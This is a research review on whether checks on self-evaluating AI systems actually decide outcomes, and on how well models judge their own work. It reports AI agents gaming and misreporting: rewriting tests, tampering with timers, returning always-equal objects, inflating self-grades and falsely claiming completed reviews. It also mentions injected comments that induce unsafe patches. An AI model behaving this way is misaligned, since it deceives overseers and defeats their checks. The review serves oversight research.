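# External checks on self-evaluating AI systems: when they decide and when they only record

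## What does it mean for a check to decide rather than record?

A self-evaluating AI system uses its own judgement, tests or metrics to help decide what happens to its work. One example is a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to speed up a function. The agent rewrites the function, edits its tests and runs them. It keeps the new version if the tests pass, and otherwise restores the old one and tries something else.

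*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that coding agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes to performance problems. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers 5,439 patches in which agents edited tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote every surviving test after the last code edit that the fix needed. Human programmers also write tests after the code, and it isn't cheating. But a test written around finished code can easily inherit the code's mistake and then pass for the wrong reason.

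The new version of the function is the candidate, and the accepted version it would replace is the incumbent. The evaluator, here the test suite, returns a verdict on the candidate. An acceptance rule turns the verdict into an action ("keep the edit if every test passes"), and rollback restores the incumbent after a rejection. Tests that the agent can write or edit are self-authored tests, and where they exist, the candidate includes both the new code and the new tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat the candidate this way in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, where language models revised programs that play Atari video games. When their protective software rejected a candidate, it restored the old program and the old tests together.

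### Flipping the verdict

One can find out whether a check decides anything without knowing whether the check is any good. Hold the candidate fixed, flip only the verdict, and look at what happens to the candidate. If the action can change, the check is a gate. If it never changes, the check is an annotation: the verdict goes on record and the decision is what it would have been anyway. In symbols,

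next state = F(incumbent, candidate, verdict)

where F stands for everything that happens after the verdict, including what people do with it. For a plain gate, F returns the candidate on a pass and the incumbent on a fail. For an annotation, F returns the same thing on both. The word "can" matters when a candidate must pass several checks. Flipping one verdict makes no difference to a candidate that another check has already failed, but the check is still a gate if there are other candidates on which it would tip the decision.

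A dashboard that shows a falling score while the release goes ahead on schedule is an annotation. So is a warning that a developer could act on but in practice always dismisses, because F describes what happens rather than what the manual provides for. A reviewer who approves everything is a harder case. Under the rules, a rejection would stop the candidate, so F does depend on the verdict, but this reviewer never rejects. The test is best run by flipping only between verdicts that the check would actually return for some candidate, and on that reading this reviewer's approval is also an annotation.

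Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a loop of this kind in a small pilot. An AI agent edited a website's sign-up pages, and in one arm the loop kept any edit the agent described as an improvement. The agent described all 18 of its edits that way, so the loop kept them all.

A check that has approved a long run of candidates may still be deciding, since the candidates may all have been good. One way to tell is to give it some candidates already known to be bad. *JAMS* (2026), an automated search for programs that make decisions with the help of a language model, did this before the search began. Its check rejected every shortcut program collected in a pilot study and let general procedures through.

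### One check, several wirings

Some software has a setting for whether a check blocks violations or only reports them. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, compares each new pod (a small unit of running software) with a security policy, and an administrator chooses how it responds to a violation. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* documentation, the "enforce" mode rejects the pod, the "audit" mode lets it in but adds an annotation to a log, and the "warn" mode lets it in but shows the user a message. The policy and the verdict can be the same in all three modes, with only the response to a violation differing.

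Im (2026) did much the same with AI agents in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The agents, built on the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a second model checked each change to the database before it took effect. In one condition, the software recorded a failed check and made the change anyway. In another, it sent the objection back to the agent, which could redraft the change up to twice, and then let the last draft through. In the strictest, it blocked a draft that still failed and ended the conversation.

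A check that can block actions can do harm when it is wrong. In Im's study, the checking model saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one shop conversation the order's status appeared at character 950. The model therefore rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, and the change never happened. If the software had only recorded the model's verdicts, the mistake would not have affected the customer. Im traced this defect in two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains. Across the whole study, blocking did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

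The retry condition falls between a gate and an annotation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the software discards an action that fails the check and asks the agent for another, but commits the next proposal unchecked once the budget of one or two revisions has run out. The check is therefore a gate for the early proposals but not for the last one. It seems able to steer the agent but not to stop it, since an agent that kept proposing the same action would eventually get it through.

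### What the system controls

There are five points at which a system may control its own evaluation:

- The metric, meaning the formula or code that turns results into a score. An agent that can edit the scoring script can raise the score without improving the work.
- The test data, meaning the cases on which the metric runs. As Guo and colleagues point out, an agent that maintains its own tests can drift towards easier cases without any intention to cheat.
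- The threshold, meaning the score that counts as a pass. A system that sets it can lower it until the candidate gets over.
- The running of the test, which includes the machine, the clock and the process that reports the result. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a report by the evaluation group METR of models tampering with the time function to trick the scoring.
- What follows from the result: keeping the candidate, rejecting it, trying again or stopping. An agent that may read a failing result and carry on regardless has control here, whoever wrote the test.

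Taking one of these away from the system does not take away the others. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks, using small models. Protecting the scoring code stopped attacks on the metric but not those that read the test data during training. Blocking access to the data stopped the second kind but not the first, so both defences were needed. Zhong and colleagues found that when they made test files read-only, models could no longer rewrite the tests but could still write code that returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. This made the test's comparison meaningless even though the file was unchanged.

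An agent's control over what happens next is hard to remove with instructions. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, note that an agent can be prompted to examine its work critically, but the prompt has no effect once the agent has declared itself finished. They moved the decision into a separate program that watches the agent and can reject its chosen candidate or reopen a run it has ended.

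A check is external when the evaluated system controls neither its metric nor its data, threshold or execution. Whether the check also gates is a separate matter, and the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues happen to contain every combination:

| | Gate | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| **External check** | A hidden audit compares candidate and incumbent, and the software rolls back clear regressions | Researchers measure performance on a hidden final evaluation and use the score only in their report |
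| **Check that the system controls** | In a comparison condition, the agent's own tests settle whether the software keeps the candidate | The software logs the agent's own test score while the hidden audit decides |

In a hidden test, such as the audit in the table, the evaluated system cannot see the cases or scores. The agent in these experiments learned only whether the software had accepted its candidate. The agent could still use its own tests for debugging, so a check that is only recorded for the current decision may still affect the next candidate.

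Park and Choi tested the same measurement as a record and as a deciding check. They counted sign-ups by simulated visitors, on a system that the agent could not reach. In two arms, a monitor recorded the count while something else decided which edits to keep. In a third, an edit was kept only if the count rose. The measurement was equally external in all three arms. An organisation with an independent evaluation may therefore have no gate that blocks edits when they fail it, and one with a strict gate may be enforcing tests that the system wrote for itself.

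### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A check that decides can still measure the wrong thing. Nearly every check scores a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome somebody wants. Passing tests, for example, is a proxy for working software. In an example from *Bounded Loops* (2026), a checker had to confirm that a runbook (written instructions for operating a system) contained seven sections, and one version of the checker passed a document with all seven headings and no text under them. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes as it is usually stated: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

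How much harm this does depends on the error in the proxy. The same work writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If G and ξ both have power-law tails, and very large discrepancies are more likely than very large values of the goal, then M and G correlate negatively among the top scorers, so a higher score tends to mean a worse outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that whether the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter a great deal.

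Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures by mechanism into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when hard optimisation pushes candidates out of the range in which the correlation held. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not improve the goal. Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of the proxy.

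An external gate can fail in these ways like any other check. Srinivasan and Paragiri had an agent work on improving the wildfire component of an ecosystem model and compared two of its candidates, which scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 on a worldwide average, a gap within the noise. But the higher-scoring candidate lowered the score for boreal forest by 0.086, against 0.004 for the other, and an outside check based only on the average would have picked that candidate. The outside judge looked at the regions separately, and the candidate with the lower average was accepted. They report this as one clean instance and don't estimate how often it happens.

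### Three scales

The question of who decides comes up at very different scales. In a single task, like the rewritten function or the shop order, a wrong verdict affects one piece of work, and a person may still catch the error later.

In a self-improvement loop, the accepted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round, so a false acceptance (letting a bad candidate through) changes the starting point for every later round. Most of the experiments with hidden tests use loops of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports on autoresearch, a fast loop that is close to self-improvement, except that the agent tunes another, much smaller model and not itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had the agent run 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster.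 The agent could edit the training file but, as the blog techntrek (2026) notes, not the evaluation code.

At a company, the candidate is a new model and the action is its release. Managers, rather than a script, carry out F, which makes it much harder to see whether a verdict could have changed anything. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says the effect of a company's internal evaluations depends on how the results are shared within the company and how much management cares about them. It recommends that audits ask whether a "sufficiently empowered decisionmaker not directly involved in the system's development or operation" reviews the system.

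## How well do AI models judge their own work?

Most studies find that models judge their own work too favourably. If their judgments were accurate, it would matter much less who controls the check, because a loop could keep whatever the model approved and an outside test would mostly confirm the model's verdicts. However, these studies cover several different problems under similar names, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

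A coding agent may approve its own faulty patch for several reasons. The model may rate the patch highly because of its style. It may grade leniently because the conversation shows the patch as its own earlier work. It may be wrong about a library the patch uses and repeat the mistake in its review. Or its training may have rewarded high self-grades regardless of the quality of the work.

### Preferring its own style

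A judge model is a language model that grades outputs or actions, and self-preference is its tendency to favour its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model recognised its own news summaries, the more it favoured them, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues recount in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). Familiarity is one proposed explanation, since a model writes text that it finds probable and judge models tend to score probable text higher. It is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly familiar to the judge and found that judges still favoured their own on a coding benchmark.

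Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight current models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure was

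self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do. All eight models showed it, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting only how often a model ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have given a different result. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges mostly put it first too, so its self-preference was a moderate 0.97.

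Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so nobody can yet say whether the models judging their own work or the other judges were more accurate.

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it is close to guessing. If it couldn't answer the question, it may not be able to grade the answers either. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. A judge that votes for the replacement about as often as for its own answer isn't favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons with older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. When they reran the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries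 than for those of other models. Some larger models kept a sizeable bias. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, though on only 58 questions.

Guesswork may also explain part of the medical result. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, and a judge that ranked at random would, on average, place those answers well above where the panel did. But guesswork can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. The panel ranked Terra's answers second overall, so random ranking would have moved them down, yet Terra placed them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect therefore seems to be real and fairly large for some current models.

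Several obvious remedies for self-preference do little. Showing the judges who wrote each answer lowered it by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names offers little protection. When judges did not have the scoring criteria, self-preference was 1.26 places in a sample of 100 questions. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some judges and increased it in others. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which at least keep one model's preferences from deciding the result. In a self-improvement loop, the same model has often written both the candidate and the incumbent, so self-preference may matter less than in a contest between models.

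### Going easier on an action because it appears as its own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied only where an action appeared, keeping the action and the judge model the same. A conversation with a language model consists of user turns, which a person or the surrounding software sends, and assistant turns, which the model writes. In the baseline, the action, such as a code patch, appeared in a user turn of a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in an assistant turn, either an earlier one or the one in which the model also gave its rating. The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

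In one set of experiments, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how correct the patches were. The projects' own tests determined which patches counted as correct. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

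When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a passing one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to as much as 1 in 9. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which is worse for a gate than the reverse because inflated ratings can let failing patches through.

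The second set of tests concerned security. The researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from the project's maintainers, with instructions to write unsafe code. They kept only the patches that had followed these instructions and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, approval was five times more likely when the patch was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated company where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

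Merely stating who wrote a patch had little effect. Average ratings of the insecure patches typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias either.

There is some contrary evidence on stated authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that no model's prose style could show, and then score one another's selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once they adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised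 its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Khullar's study counted half a point either way as a small effect, so the two results are closer than they sound. Labels may also have more influence when there is no right answer to check, as with story elements.

Self-attribution bias is easy to miss in testing. Khullar and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches, placed in the assistant's turn as if Sonnet had written them, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was generally strongest when the model was rating work it had actually written. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' patches may therefore miss the bias, set a threshold from those results, and then use the monitor on its own patches, where it does worse.

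*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models identical errors, either as someone else's work or as part of their own output, and the models often corrected an error only when it was presented as someone else's. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the average by 89.3%, so the models could evidently find the error in most cases. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the problem to training data with few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

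Software can remove much of the self-attribution bias by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes fairly little computation, though more than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. It is less clear whether this works as well after a long run, when a reviewer needs more of the history to understand the action, because Khullar's tests were short. A new conversation also can't supply knowledge that the model lacked when it wrote the patch.

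### Sharing the ignorance that caused the error

Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to recheck their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), rechecking often failed and sometimes lowered performance, whereas reliable outside feedback raised it. One reason performance fell is that a model asked to recheck its work may abandon a correct answer.

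The models in that study date from 2023. Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves, with some success; *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several such methods. But stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected their errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but those that remain tend to be harder for them to detect.

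*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) works out how little such a review can be worth. The key quantity is the probability that the reviewer accepts an answer that is wrong:

κ = Pr(accept | wrong)

If a reviewer accepts a fraction κ of wrong answers, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/κ, and only if it accepts every right answer does it reach that limit. For example, if it accepts 99% of wrong answers, its acceptance raises a 50% probability that an answer is right to at most about 50.3%.

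Having a model review its own answer repeatedly may not help. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that its review passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. One pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 67%. If five reviews made their mistakes independently, five passes would raise it to 97%. But if all five miss the same errors because of the same gap in the model's knowledge, the probability stays at 67%, and anyone who counts the passes as separate evidence will be far too confident.

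The formal argument assumes that the review contains no information about whether the answer is right beyond the answer itself and the shared blind spots. Running the code, checking a proof by machine or looking up a fact can add such information. A judge from another model family can too, if its blind spots are different. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* also recommends giving the same model a fresh context, without the reasoning that led to the error. That should help more when the error came from the conversation than when it came from training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a critique isn't outside evidence just because it came from a separate model call.

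Models seem to lack some of the knowledge they need to judge research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. They then tested whether models could pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. A system that chose its own research directions would need this ability, although the study did not test self-evaluation as such.

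With so few pairs, the TASTE result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. The researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and the benchmark keeps only preferences that they held with strong confidence. The labels are also opinions about proposals, not results of the research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right.

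### Grades that earn a reward

The problems described so far can arise even when a model gains nothing from a high grade. But in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, the model's grade of its own work can become the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies whether this leads to wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

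Their argument for why it should happen assumes that claiming a perfect score always earns a reward of 1, while honest work and grading earn at most r on average, with r below 1. Each round's reward counts γ times as much as the previous round's, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A model that always claims a perfect score earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. A model that is honest once and then always claims a perfect score earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r for any γ. The incentive to claim a perfect score is therefore greatest on tasks that the model does badly.

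Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks: telling whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the first, the model gave no grade and an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model graded itself, but its grade was only recorded and the outside score still set the reward. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the reward, not from self-grading itself.

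When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong are clear, inflation was near zero or negative when the grade didn't set the reward. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 for summaries to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from how accuracy was measured. A summary was scored by its word overlap with a reference text, and even a good summary can score low on that. The difference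 between the two conditions is therefore stronger evidence of inflation than the 0.55 alone.

Taking the self-grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation in these models. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for models with more awareness of their situation. If a model could work out that its grades influence whether people trust it, deploy it or train on its outputs, it would have a reason to inflate them even without a direct reward. Africa and Ting did not test this, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are poor evidence for the behavior of much larger ones.

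### False reports of success

An agent's report that it has finished a job is also a self-evaluation, and often the only one its user reads. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such reports with what had happened in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they told the customer that they had completed the request when the database showed otherwise. These false reports made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

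The rate also varied with the setting. False success accounted for nearly half of the failures in airline and shop conversations, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the customer could check in only one setting, which may differ from the others in other ways.

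Advani gave transcripts to five separate judge models, using five kinds of prompt, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges a full specification of the task did not help. They tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of completion, so a separate judge can repeat the agent's error if it relies on the agent's account. A simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. When it flagged a tenth of all conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. It would probably lose some of this advantage against agents that had learned to avoid the wording it relies on.

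The problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve current models on five file-review jobs, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line of it appeared in the agent's work, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

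The agent's own record shows which files it opened, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training has rewarded reports that look successful, which would link these reports to the inflated grades in Africa and Ting's experiment. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Even so, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. These rates probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, because the five jobs were demanding and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce it.

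### Where self-evaluation helps

GPT-5 had the clearest success in these experiments when it reviewed its own patches in a new conversation. Its AUROC of 0.99 means that it nearly always rated a passing patch above a failing one. Khullar and colleagues had picked issues that a weaker model failed to solve, so they were not trivial. For work of this kind, a developer could reasonably use self-review to decide which patches to test first.

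Self-evaluation can also help when it leads to new information. If a model judges that its code may be wrong, it can run the code and get a result that doesn't depend on its own judgment. Even partial outside information is useful. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues (2024) in which models corrected their reasoning better when they were given the location of the error.

A model's criticism of its own work may deserve more weight than its approval. The biases described above mostly push towards approval, which is weak evidence if the model would also have approved bad work. A complaint is stronger evidence, provided that the model seldom complains about good work. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, agents that reported incomplete coverage missed 77% of the planted defects, so their reports were well worth acting on. This suggests using self-review to send work back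 but not to accept it. However, the models that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes abandoned right answers when reviewing them, so a loop that acted on every complaint would discard some good candidates.

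## Can adding metrics or benchmarks repair a loop the system controls?

Adding metrics helps when the new ones separate good candidates from bad ones in ways the old ones don't. Many new metrics don't help because they miss the same flaws as the old ones. If the system can keep revising its work until everything passes, even useful metrics lose much of their value. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so inside a loop it works like any other metric.

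### The case for adding metrics

If a developer judged a rewritten function only by its running time, a function that instantly returns a wrong answer would score best. A correctness test would reject it, and a memory limit would reject a version that stores thousands of answers in advance. Every metric misses some flaws, but if the metrics miss different flaws, a candidate that passes all of them has few ways left to be bad.

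*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. If the reward models have no bias in common, so that their errors cancel out on average, training on the mean of n reward models approaches the best achievable result as n grows. The bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound.

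Experiments also support this. In *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), several language models checked candidate answers to the same question. Accuracy rose in most cases as verifiers were added, by up to 10% for large models and 20% for small ones. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising as the number of candidate answers increased to 256 per problem, while two simpler selection methods levelled off much earlier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combining verifiers improved performance by up to 8.5% over the best single verifier.

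These verifiers selected among finished answers, which the model did not revise in response. A self-improvement loop puts more optimization pressure on its metrics because the system revises its work in response to them.

### How much can the evidence tell?

Guo and colleagues state a limit on what any acceptance rule can achieve with its evidence, which is all the information the rule uses about a candidate, such as test results, scores and the agent's own report. Let P₊ be the distribution of evidence from good candidates and P₋ the distribution from bad ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a single pass-or-fail metric, TV is the difference between the pass rates of good and bad candidates.

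An acceptance rule amounts to a set A of results on which it accepts the candidate. Its error rates are

false rejection = 1 − P₊(A)

false acceptance = P₋(A)

and adding them gives

false rejection + false acceptance = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)] ≥ 1 − TV

because the difference in brackets can't exceed TV for any choice of A. The false rejection rate is a share of the good candidates and the false acceptance rate a share of the bad ones. A rule that ignores the evidence and accepts everything has a sum of 1, as does a rule that rejects everything.

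The table applies the bound to some made-up pass rates.

| Evidence | TV | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| One metric that 95% of good candidates and 85% of bad ones pass | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ten copies of that metric | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ten different metrics with the same pass rates and independent errors | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One outside test that 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones pass | 0.80 | 0.20 |

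Ten copies of a test always return the same verdict, so they provide no more information than one. Ten different tests written by the same agent can be nearly as redundant if they all rest on the same mistaken idea of the task. This may be why stricter rules for self-written tests did not reliably help in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Errors are independent here if, among good candidates and separately among bad ones, passing one metric doesn't make a candidate any more likely to pass another. The best rule for ten such metrics is to accept only candidates that pass all ten. This accepts 60% of the good candidates (0.95¹⁰) and 20% of the bad ones (0.85¹⁰). That is a large improvement, but the loop now rejects four good candidates in ten. Matching the single outside test would take 56 of these metrics.

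The outside test does better in this example only because its assumed pass rates are further apart. An outside test that 95% of good and 85% of bad candidates pass would be just as weak as the self-written one. As Guo and colleagues point out, the bound does not show that a system's own evidence is always uninformative, and a new signal helps only if it makes good and bad candidates easier to tell apart. The bound also weights both errors equally, although a false acceptance may do far more harm than a false rejection. Nobody can calculate TV from the metrics alone, because the calculation requires knowing which candidates are actually good.

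### What happens when the system optimises against the metrics?

The pass rates in the table are for candidates that nobody has tuned to the metrics. In a loop, the agent sees which metrics failed and tries again.

Suppose the agent may submit up to ten versions of its work to the ten independent metrics. Revisions never change whether the work is good or bad, and each version has an independent chance of passing all ten metrics, 60% for good work and 20% for bad. Good work then almost always gets through, but so does bad work 89% of the time. If acceptance depends only on whether some version passed every metric, TV falls from 0.40 to 0.11. The sum of the error rates is then at least 0.89, about the same as with one metric.

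The agent can cause this without cheating, just by trying until it passes. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of feedback, which is that a revision may fix the work. It also suggests an easy improvement, which is to have the rule take into account the number of attempts, since bad work will usually need more of them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study that shows a similar effect. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast a kernel ran on its own, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole model, which the researchers measured separately. The share of tasks in which the kernel ran faster on its own but training did not speed up rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to look for this problem in their own work reduced it at some settings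 but not others. On a second set of tasks, it gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made the problem worse.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an automated search through about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Results on held-out metrics lagged behind results on the metrics the search optimised. The paper recommends tracking additional metrics that the search does not optimise. On this account, adding metrics helps partly because some of them stay outside the loop. Even a hidden metric becomes a less reliable check if the loop uses its results often enough.

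### When an average hides the damage

Sometimes the problem is a score that combines too much. In the wildfire experiment of Srinivasan and Paragiri, the candidate with the slightly higher worldwide average did serious damage in boreal forest.

The ecosystem model predicted too much burning in several regions with few fires. A formula that lowered its predictions raised the score in those regions, but it also lowered predictions in boreal forest, which does burn. An average score can easily hide this. With twenty equally weighted regions, for example, a gain of less than 0.005 in each of the others would be enough to offset the 0.086 fall in boreal forest's score. The problem is likely to be worst near a strong baseline, where candidates' average scores differ so little that noise can determine which scores higher.

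Breaking the score down by region revealed the damage. Regional scores are additional metrics, so the case supports the argument for adding more. It also shows that an independent outside check isn't enough if it relies on the same average.

Having regional scores available was not enough either. The standard instructions already included checking regional results, but an agent working without the outside judge still made results worse in the boreal regions. (The agents never saw the researchers' particular groupings of regions.) The outside judge ran on the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so its better choice probably didn't come from greater ability.

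### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judge models is the easiest way to get more verdicts on work that no simple test can score. How much they add depends on whether they make different mistakes from one another.

Researchers saw this problem in reward models before they saw it in judges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But the language models trained against these groups still learned to produce outputs that every member overrated, because all the members made similar errors.

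Later work found shared errors across models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement must come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would attract people too. But agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that still holds, better judges may also be less independent of each other.

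Shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

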